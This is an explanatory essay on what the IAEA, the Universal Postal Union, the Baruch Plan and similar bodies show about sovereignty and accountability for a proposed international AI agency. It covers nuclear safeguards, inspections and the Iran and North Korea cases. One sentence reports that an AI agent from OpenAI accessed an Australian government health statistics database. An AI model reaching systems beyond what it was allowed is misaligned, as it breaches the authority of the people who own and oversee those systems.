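# International agencies for AI, energy and space: what the IAEA, WHO, aviation and radio regulators show about sovereignty and accountability

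## What does a state give up when it joins an international agency?

Governments set up international agencies together to deal with matters that cross borders, such as nuclear material, epidemics, air safety and radio interference. In September 2026, leaders and foreign ministers from twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The call urged UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and enable verification, meaning agreed ways of checking that parties keep their commitments. A News reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, one of the call's two initiators, compared the institution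 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The call does not create an agency or set thresholds, and governments would still have to negotiate those details, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

A state that joins an international agency could give up almost none of its sovereignty or a great deal of it, depending on the powers that members write into the founding agreement. Sovereignty is a state's legal authority to make and enforce the rules on its own territory without outside direction.

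### Treaties, organisations and UN agencies

A treaty is a written agreement under international law that generally binds only the states that consent to it. No world legislature can impose one. International law works between states rather than above them, as Ku and Diehl put it in *International Law* (2009), and each state does its own legislating, judging and enforcing, which a national constitution divides among separate institutions. Some treaties create no institution, including the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how states make and interpret treaties.

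Other treaties set up an international organisation, usually with an assembly of all members, a smaller council and a permanent staff called the secretariat. The organisation cannot necessarily give its members orders. Even UN resolutions are generally not binding, as Ku and Diehl note. The main exception is Security Council decisions, which all UN members have agreed in advance to carry out.

A UN specialised agency is an international organisation with its own treaty, members and budget that has signed a cooperation agreement with the UN. The World Health Organization (WHO), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, which deals with radio frequencies, are all specialised agencies. The World Tourism Organization is one too, so the status indicates very little about an agency's power. The IAEA is an autonomous body rather than a specialised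 agency, and it reports to the General Assembly and, on matters of peace and security, to the Security Council. Governments also work through groups with no founding treaty, such as the G7 and the G20, where promises carry political weight but are not legally binding.

Signing a treaty limits what a state may do afterwards, but the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, ruled in 1923 that this is not a loss of sovereignty. German officials had stopped the steamship Wimbledon, which was carrying munitions for Poland, at the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles opened the canal to ships of every nation at peace with Germany. Germany argued that its sovereignty gave it the right to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The court ruled against Germany because the right to enter into binding agreements is itself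 an attribute of sovereignty.

The case fits the principle awkwardly, because Germany had signed at Versailles under threat of renewed war. The political scientist Stephen Krasner observes that power is unequal enough among states for stronger ones to coerce weaker ones or impose terms on them. So consent comes in degrees, and a small country that needs air links or foreign mail has less choice about joining than the treaty's wording implies.

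### Delegation and pooling

Political scientists call what members transfer "authority". *International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) defines this as "the power to make collective decisions based on a recognized obligation to obey". States can delegate authority by letting an international body's staff or court act or decide on their behalf. They can also pool it by deciding together by majority vote, so a state may have to accept a decision it opposed.

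The owners of flats in a shared building delegate when they hire a manager and let her choose the plumber and chase late payers. They pool when they vote by majority on a new roof, and the ground-floor owner who voted against it still has to pay a share.

Hooghe, Marks and their colleagues built the Measure of International Authority to estimate how much authority states give to international organisations. Their *MIA Dataset* (2017) covers 76 organisations, from the African Union to the Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine. As *Measuring International Authority* (2017) explains, they estimate delegation and pooling for each organisation in each year, looking at particular areas and stages of decision making, such as drafting a proposal or taking the final decision. They then combine these estimates into one score for delegation and one for pooling. The release described on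 the data page *International authority* (2023) covers 1950 to 2019. The scores are based on formal rules, so they measure the powers an organisation has, whether or not it uses them.

The main result for anyone designing a new agency is that an organisation can have a good deal of delegation and little pooling, or the reverse. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) traces both to the range of subjects an organisation covers and the number of its members. Delegation makes it easier for states to work together, which becomes harder as an organisation grows larger and broader. Pooling depends on whether states will give up the national veto. Vetoes become more of a nuisance as membership grows, but giving one up becomes riskier as the range of subjects widens, because a government cannot predict where it will be outvoted. On that reasoning, states would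 accept majority votes more readily in a large agency with a narrow technical remit than in one with a general mandate. An AI agency's remit might not stay narrow for long.

### What the loss consists of

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call what a state gives up by joining "sovereignty costs". These are lowest when a state gets a result on one issue that it would not have chosen. They are higher when it loses the authority to decide in a whole field, and highest when an outside body comes between the state and its own citizens or territory. Governments are least able to foresee the sovereignty costs of delegation, since a minister signing a treaty cannot know how a court will rule on it in twenty years' time.

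*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) applies Abbott and Snidal's scheme to AI. Under this scheme, law is hard when its rules are precise and legally binding and a third party has authority to interpret and enforce them. It is softer if it falls short on any of these. An agreement that governments "should take appropriate steps to test powerful models" would fall short on all three, because it is vague, does not bind and gives no outsider a say in what it means. A rule obliging each government to test every model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic operations, a common measure of computing power) before its release would be precise and binding, but each government would still judge its own conduct. If a panel could make final rulings on disputed cases, a government that read the rule in its own favour could be overruled.

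States accept these losses because of what they get in return. A state has more to lose by breaking a binding commitment, which makes other states' promises easier to believe, and a government that admits inspectors also gets its rivals inspected. Less binding arrangements are quicker to agree and easier to adjust when nobody yet knows which rules will work. Erdélyi and Goldsmith propose an arrangement closer to this kind, an International Artificial Intelligence Organization that would host discussion and set standards.

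Sovereignty can mean legal authority or actual control, and a state can have one without the other. In *Sovereignty*, Krasner argues that states have never been as sovereign as people suppose. He distinguishes four kinds of sovereignty: international legal sovereignty (recognition by other states), Westphalian sovereignty (the right to exclude outside authority), domestic sovereignty (effective control within the country) and interdependence sovereignty (the ability to regulate the movement of goods, people, capital and information across the border). The review *Sovereignty Organized Hypocrisy* explains that these are logically independent, so a state can have one and lack another. In *Recognition Organized Hypocrisy Once Again*, Krasner points to countries that every other government recognises but whose own government controls little of the territory. Rulers have usually respected recognition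 but have violated the right to exclude outside authority much more often. Krasner uses "organized hypocrisy" for the general pattern in which a norm survives although conduct departs from it.

In Krasner's terms, a state that joins an agency uses its legal sovereignty to give up some Westphalian sovereignty, often in the hope of recovering control over its borders. This exchange can benefit a state that has already lost that control. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Australia's prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an AI agent from the American company OpenAI had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia had undisputed legal authority over the database, but that authority had not kept the agent out.

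### Six questions to ask of any agency

Six narrower questions are more useful for comparing a nuclear inspectorate with a health organisation than the single question of how much sovereignty each one takes. A low answer to any of the six means the state keeps authority, and a high answer means the agency gains it.

| Question | Low answer | High answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can it bind a state that disagrees? | It gives advice, or every member has a veto | A majority vote binds the minority, with no way to opt out |
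| Can it look inside? | Governments report on themselves | Inspectors enter places of their own choosing at short notice |
| Who judges a breach? | Each government judges its own conduct | A court or panel rules, and the accused state cannot block it |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing, or a critical report | Other members must impose penalties such as trade sanctions |
| Does it own or run anything? | An office and a staff | Laboratories, reactors, satellites or computing centres |
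| How does a state leave? | By letter, with effect within months | It has no right to leave, or its duties outlast its membership by years |

Many arrangements fall in between. For example, aviation rules bind a state unless it formally declares that it departs from them, an arrangement known as standards with opt-out. Pooling depends mainly on whether an agency can bind a state that disagrees, and delegation on who inspects, who judges and who runs the facilities.

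The answers to these questions cannot simply be added up, because they affect one another. A majority may be able to bind every member on paper, but if nobody can inspect what members do and breaches have no consequences, a government loses little by ignoring the vote. *The International Authority Database*, a separate data set, similarly treats both monitoring and enforcement as necessary to ensure that members carry out an organisation's decisions. The right to leave affects all the other answers, since a state that can leave next month can soon take back the authority it gave up.

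### The Universal Postal Union

A state that joins the Universal Postal Union can be bound by rules it voted against. Governments founded the union in 1874 to replace a complicated set of two-country postal agreements, and it is now a UN specialised agency with 192 members. Its Congress, in which each member has one vote, normally meets every four years to revise the convention that governs international mail. The revised convention applies to all members, and a country that wants an exception has to ask the Congress for one.

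On the other measures of what a state gives up, the Universal Postal Union scores low. It has no inspectors with a right to enter sorting offices. Arbitrators settle disputes between members. If a country obstructs mail passing through its territory, the other members may stop exchanging mail with it. The secretariat in Bern supplies software and helps postal services settle accounts, but it does not carry letters. A member may leave on one year's notice.

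In October 2018 the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union. It objected to the rates that postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail, which in its view made it cheaper to send a small parcel from China than to post one within America. An extraordinary Congress in September 2019 allowed countries to set their own rates, with an early start for those that receive the most mail, and the United States stayed. The majority's rule had bound the United States only until it seriously threatened to leave. A small country has the same right to leave but would have got much less by invoking it, because it depends more on exchanging parcels with the rest of the world than the rest of the world does on exchanging parcels with it.

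### Power taken from states and power taken from voters

Opponents of international agencies often combine two complaints, that the agency would take power from states and that it would take power from voters. Donald Trump made the first when he told the UN General Assembly that his country would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Xinhua reported in *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser Michael Kratsios similarly warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. "Take back control", the slogan of the British campaign to leave the European Union, expressed both complaints, which probably made it more effective.

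Joining an agency can affect a state's sovereignty and its government's accountability at home in different ways. If every government keeps a veto, no state gives up anything without agreeing to it. But if ministers and officials settle the rules in closed meetings abroad, and parliament can only accept or reject the finished text, the government of the day gains power at the legislature's expense. If the agency instead decides by majority, and each parliament instructs its delegate in public and debates the outcome, a country may be outvoted and so lose authority as a state. Its citizens would still have more influence over its position than they had when it was settled in closed meetings.

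Vetoes, opt-outs and the right to leave quickly protect states, but they don't protect a voter whose own government is happy with the arrangement. Published reasons for decisions, parliamentary scrutiny and courts that will hear a complaint help her.

Both complaints also assume that the state or its voters hold the power to begin with. That is doubtful for frontier AI in much of the world, where a few companies in other countries decide what to build and when to release it. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, told the same General Assembly that countries must learn to audit these models "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". An agency might give a country without a frontier developer its first formal say in the matter, though it would have only one vote among 190 or so.

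## What can the IAEA make a state do?

IAEA inspectors measure the uranium in other countries' nuclear plants, seal the containers and leave cameras running between visits. Very few international bodies have comparable powers on a state's territory. The inspectors' right to do this comes from an agreement the state has signed, and the agency has no force to send in if the state stops honouring it.

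Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to spread the peaceful use of nuclear energy and prevent its military use. The agency checks whether nuclear material has gone to weapons through safeguards, which are accounting, cameras, seals and inspections. Under its Statute, quoted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the agency applies safeguards when the parties to an arrangement, or a single state, ask for them. A state does not become subject to inspections just by joining.

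### The bargain behind the inspections

Most countries have to ask for safeguards because of a second treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It treats the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) differently from the rest. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. In return, these countries keep the right to civil nuclear energy, with a promise of help, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no date by which they must disarm. Nuclear plants stay in national hands, whereas under the American Baruch Plan of 1946 an international authority would have owned the dangerous ones.

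The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. Each has made a "voluntary offer", a list of civil plants from which the agency may choose some to inspect, and each may take material off the list. The United States made the first such promise in 1967, because West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not their American competitors. The agency's 2024 conclusions for all five countries cover 10 selected facilities, according to a table that JAEA, Japan's nuclear research agency, compiled from IAEA figures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and admit inspectors only to particular plants.

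Indian governments have long called this arrangement discriminatory, and it is. The defence is that none of the five would have signed a treaty that disarmed them, so a treaty with equal duties would have lacked its most important members. That explains the terms agreed in 1968, but it is a weaker justification for them today, because the five have kept their weapons and other states cite this when the agency asks them for more access.

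### From a signature to a yearly conclusion

The IAEA negotiates these agreements from a model, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, the state must report all the nuclear material it holds. It also gives the agency design information on each plant, so the agency can decide where to measure. After that, the state keeps the accounts and the agency's inspectors audit them.

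The accounts work much like a warehouse's. State and agency divide the nuclear industry into areas small enough for staff to measure whatever enters and leaves. The state reports each month's changes in stock, and from time to time the operator stops and measures everything present. The result is a figure for each area:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

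Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. The books show 90 kg. If the operator finds 89.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error could explain it.

They judge such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first nuclear bomb. The agency puts this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and these amounts allow for waste in manufacture. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises the share. Uranium is "highly enriched" from 20%, and weapons generally use about 90%. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long objected that a skilled designer could use less.

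The IAEA uses its figures for significant quantities mainly to plan inspections. Under the model agreement, safeguards exist for the "timely detection" of the loss of significant quantities, and the agency needs numbers to decide how many containers to open and how often. It aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, and within about a year if it is low-enriched uranium.

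A large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, with a measurement error of 1%, could lose 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without the accounts proving it. Seals and cameras partly make up for this, because inspectors do not need to remeasure material that has stayed behind an unbroken seal and in view of a working camera. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge", and if they lose it they have to measure the material again.

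The model agreement also caps routine inspection. A reactor may receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. For a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the cap is 30 × √E inspector-days or 450, whichever is higher, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and yearly throughput, in kilograms of plutonium or a weighted equivalent for uranium. The cap is therefore 900 inspector-days for a plant handling 900 kg of plutonium and only twice that for one handling 3,600 kg, although measurement error grows with the quantity. The agency must give 24 hours' notice at plants with the most sensitive material and a week's notice elsewhere, though it may make some routine visits unannounced.

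Each year the agency draws a conclusion for each state, and how much it can conclude depends on what the state has signed. Some states have added an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, and JAEA's table gives the full breakdown:

| Agreement in force | States | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol | 137 | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use (75 states); declared material did (61); none possible (1) |
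| Full safeguards agreement only | 45 | Declared material stayed in peaceful use (31); none possible (14) |
| Agreement for particular plants, outside the NPT | 3 | The items under inspection stayed in peaceful use |
| Voluntary offer by a recognised weapon state | 5 | Material under inspection at 10 selected facilities stayed in peaceful use, unless the state had withdrawn it |

The 15 states with no conclusion have very little nuclear material, and they still use an old annex that suspends most checks.

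IAEA safeguards cost little by the standards of national security. In the early 2020s the agency had around 275 inspectors and a regular safeguards budget of about €150 million a year. In 2024 its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at more than 1,300 facilities. That is roughly €115,000 a facility.

### Where the inspectors have to stop

A state may turn down any inspector. Under the IAEA model agreement, the agency's Director General proposes each person by name and nationality. The state has 30 days to accept or refuse, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals impede inspection, the matter goes to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that direct the agency between its annual conferences. In September 2023 Iran used its right of refusal to bar several inspectors. Director General Rafael Grossi said they made up about a third of the most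 experienced group working there.

The model agreement also limits where inspectors may go. To check the state's first report, they may visit any location that the report lists as holding nuclear material. Once the detailed arrangements are in place, routine inspectors may visit only "strategic points", which are places in each plant that the state and the agency have agreed on in advance. State officials may accompany the inspectors, who may not operate equipment or give orders to staff.

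To go anywhere else, the agency needs a special inspection, which it can seek when the state's information is not enough for it to do its job. It must first consult the state, and it gets the extra access "in agreement with the State". If the two disagree, either may take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision binds both. If the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to act without waiting for the arbitrators. A state that refused would be in breach, but the inspectors would still not have access.

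These limits let Iraq hide a weapons programme. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969, and by 1990 inspectors were visiting its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and finding the declared reactor fuel in place. Iraqi scientists were trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at sites that Iraq had never declared. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, they also began a crash effort to use the safeguarded fuel for a bomb, but allied bombing cut it short.

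The IAEA discovered the scale of Iraq's nuclear programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to let inspectors into places it had not declared. The UN Security Council made this access a condition of the ceasefire in April 1991, and within months inspectors had found the enrichment work.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA cited Iraq, where a full safeguards agreement had not exposed the nuclear weapons programme, and later events in North Korea as reasons to look also for material and activities that states had not declared. Inspectors needed new legal authority for some of this work. In May 1997 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, which each state may add to its safeguards agreement.

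A state with a protocol has to declare much more, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, workshops that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may also swab surfaces, since a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal work that ended years earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting any place it names outside the state's declared sites, but only two hours' notice for certain inspections at declared facilities, and less in exceptional circumstances.

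Inspectors still cannot go wherever they like. A state may cover equipment unrelated to their question. If it cannot admit them to a place outside its declared sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them at a neighbouring place or by some other means.

As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, 144 of which also had Additional Protocols. Brazil and Egypt were among those without a Protocol. Brazil's stated reason was that it would accept no new duties until the nuclear-weapon states had moved further towards disarmament. The unequal bargain of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty thus limits the agency's access.

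Inspectors can do a great deal without a protocol if the government wants them to succeed, as South Africa's did. The country had secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. Inspectors used years of operating records from its enrichment plant to check whether its declared uranium matched what the plant could have produced. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the bombs to parliament, and his government let the inspectors go wherever they asked. They confirmed that South Africa had dismantled the weapons. De Klerk's government wanted trade and diplomatic acceptance, which it could get only if other countries believed it had disarmed.

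### What follows a breach

The inspectors report to the Director General, who reports to the Board, and the Board decides by majority vote whether a state has complied. The accused state cannot block the vote. It can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not a Board finding that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. By accepting this process, a state gives up more authority than most treaties require.

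The IAEA's power to punish a state is far weaker than its power to judge one. Under the Statute, the Board can call on the state to put matters right, suspend the agency's help and ask for equipment and materials back. The member states in the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. Losing a training programme is unlikely to deter a country that is building a bomb. Heavier penalties have to come from the Security Council, to which the Board can report the state. Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that enforcement often depends on the preferences of individual nations, especially the superpowers. The Council can order sanctions or military action, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and they are the same five countries that the NPT recognises as weapon states.

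The dispute with North Korea went through each stage of this procedure. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and brought its safeguards agreement into force in 1992. Samples that inspectors took at Yongbyon, its main nuclear centre, did not match its declaration and suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions.

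North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the NPT the day before it would have taken effect. In June 1994 the Board cut off most of the agency's technical help, and North Korea gave up its IAEA membership. Under a deal with the United States that October, it froze its reactors for eight years while inspectors monitored them. It expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it had left the NPT. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

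A member may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and under the model agreement safeguards last only as long as the state belongs to the treaty. A country can therefore acquire civil nuclear technology with the help that membership brings, then withdraw and put it beyond the inspectors' reach three months later. Governments disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, but the dispute makes little practical difference at its Yongbyon nuclear site, where the IAEA has no inspectors. *Safeguards in 2025* lists being ready to return to North Korea "if and when requested" among the agency's priorities.

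The agency has not demanded a special inspection since 1993, even in Syria, where Israel bombed a suspected reactor in 2007. If a state refused such a demand and the Security Council did not respond, other governments would see that they could refuse with little consequence.

### Iran before and after June 2025

Enforcement has worked better when no permanent member of the Security Council stood in the way. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes the first Iranian case. An exiled opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors found that Iran had broken its obligations, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive monitoring in exchange for sanctions relief. The IAEA verified that Iran kept to the terms at first. The United States left the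 deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and as these tightened, Iran reduced its compliance.

The second case began with uranium traces at places Iran had never declared. The Board asked Grossi for a full assessment, which he delivered in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of them.

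Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes what happened to the inspections in Iran. The agency stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Grossi replied that no circumstances allow a state to suspend a safeguards agreement. Iran's has been in force since 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). In Cairo that September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections.

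Under the Cairo agreement, inspectors went back to undamaged facilities. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* lists the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran research reactor and three other sites in the capital. Iran did not let inspectors into the bombed enrichment plants. It declared the agreement over on 20 November 2025, the day the Board adopted another resolution on Iran. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that by November, the only visit the agency could cite was one to Bushehr in September.

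The agency calculates that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% just before the first attacks. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half significant quantities, which is why news reports speak of ten bombs, though Iran would first have to enrich it further. Inspectors are supposed to detect the loss of a single significant quantity of such material within about a month. When Grossi reported in November 2026, they had not seen any of this stock for 17 months, and he said the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", as quoted in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium was unaccounted for.

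That wording describes only what the agency knows and is not evidence that Iran has moved material towards a weapon. Some of the stock may lie under rubble. The agency does not know the location of one enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were to visit it on the day the bombing began.

The Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council 15 months after finding it in breach, because the report needed a separate vote. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the 9 September 2026 vote as 23 in favour, 3 against (Russia, China and Niger) and 8 abstentions. In Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an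 exercise in futility", since Russia and China could block whatever followed. Eight days after the vote, the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who were to monitor UN sanctions on Iran. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports 11 votes in favour.

Those sanctions exist because the negotiators of the 2015 deal found a way round the veto. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions became legally binding again on 27 September. Russia and China say that the snapback was invalid and that the sanctions lapsed for good in October 2025. The Council's sanctions committee for Iran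 has no chair and cannot work, and the snapback has not brought the inspectors back.

Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that what the Board called non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran has since claimed that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens it. These arguments do not answer the June 2025 finding, which concerned undeclared sites and predated the attacks. They have more force against the demand for immediate access. The agency acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, and Grossi has said that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and the agency's Statute.

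A government that expects inspectors' reports to be used to choose targets or justify war has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has nothing to hide, and the agency cannot solve this problem alone. Before June 2025 its inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost daily, and attacks followed its findings in 2025 and again in 2026. The United States has since offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi had to write to Tehran that the agency would try to protect confidential information.

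Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In his November report he asked for less, proposing "gradual measures" towards a return of the inspectors. Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", but not all cooperation. At the Board on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran was still a member of the NPT, so it still had a duty to admit the inspectors.

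## Has an international body ever owned or shared out energy?

The IAEA inspects nuclear plants but does not own them, so a government that stops cooperating still has the plants. In 1946 the United States proposed giving the most dangerous ones to an international authority. The plan failed, and governments have not made a transfer on that scale since. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has legal title to the plutonium and enriched uranium in its member states but leaves power companies free to use them. The IAEA owns one small store of reactor fuel. The International Energy Agency, founded by oil-importing countries, has never applied its rules for dividing scarce oil among its members.

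### The American plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, wanted a plan to offer the commission, so he set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of a public power company (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who did most of the work, which they finished in March.

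The consultants first considered inspecting national plants but decided that inspection alone would not be enough. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so an inspector has to work out what the owner intends. If only an international authority may mine uranium or separate plutonium, anyone else who does so is in breach. In the words of Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The consultants also thought that a body that only carried out inspections would struggle to find qualified staff, while an authority with its own laboratories would employ people who understood the latest research and could spot new dangers.

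This rule makes a breach easier to recognise but not necessarily easier to find. Iraq hid a good part of its nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s, though the consultants had believed that nobody could hide an effort running from the mine to the bomb. But the inspectors in Iraq had much less access than the 1946 plan would have given them.

The consultants called their agency the Atomic Development Authority. It would have controlled the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and plutonium plants, and had the sole right to research atomic explosives. Countries could have done most other research and, under licence, run power reactors on fuel leased from the authority. The consultants assumed that the authority could "denature" this fuel so that nobody could make a bomb with it, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that this is not technically possible. The authority would have spread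 its plants across many countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would have a decisive lead.

The consultants did not settle how anyone would hold this authority to account, writing only that members would have to work it out with "extraordinary care and ingenuity". They also left open how to compensate countries for their uranium and which mines should operate when the world did not need them all. So staff who answered to no electorate could have decided whether a mining region had work.

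President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the American proposal to the UN. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also went much further on punishment than Acheson and Lilienthal had, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The treaty would fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. Baruch argued that time would be short, since a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

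### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the plan's steps favoured the United States. The plan began with a survey of uranium deposits, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secrets while the Americans kept their bombs. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, its uranium and the state of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the first stage without losing much.

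Soviet leaders also feared that inspections would reveal targets for a preventive attack, and Iran has raised a similar objection since June 2025. The Soviets expected to be outvoted, too. In a later UN debate, the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called the proposed agency "an international trust dominated by the United States", according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. India supported the plan in substance but objected to international ownership of uranium while oil stayed in private hands. The British delegate, Hector McNeil, replied that giving up some sovereign rights was a normal part of international collaboration.

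Andrei Gromyko presented the Soviet alternative five days after Baruch's speech. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violators under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain. The Americans would therefore have disarmed first, with little assurance that anyone else was complying. In November, according to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. These bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

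On 31 December 1946 ten members of the Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could block them in the Security Council. Baruch had concentrated on abolishing the veto, but Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered, because the only serious response to a great power breaking the treaty would be war, and the other signatories would not need the Council's permission for that.

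Historians disagree about how sincere the American offer was. Gregg Herken attributes Baruch's changes partly to vanity, since Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. Shane Maddock, another historian Zaidi and Dafoe cite, suggests that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda from the start. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough, and that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating mainly for show.

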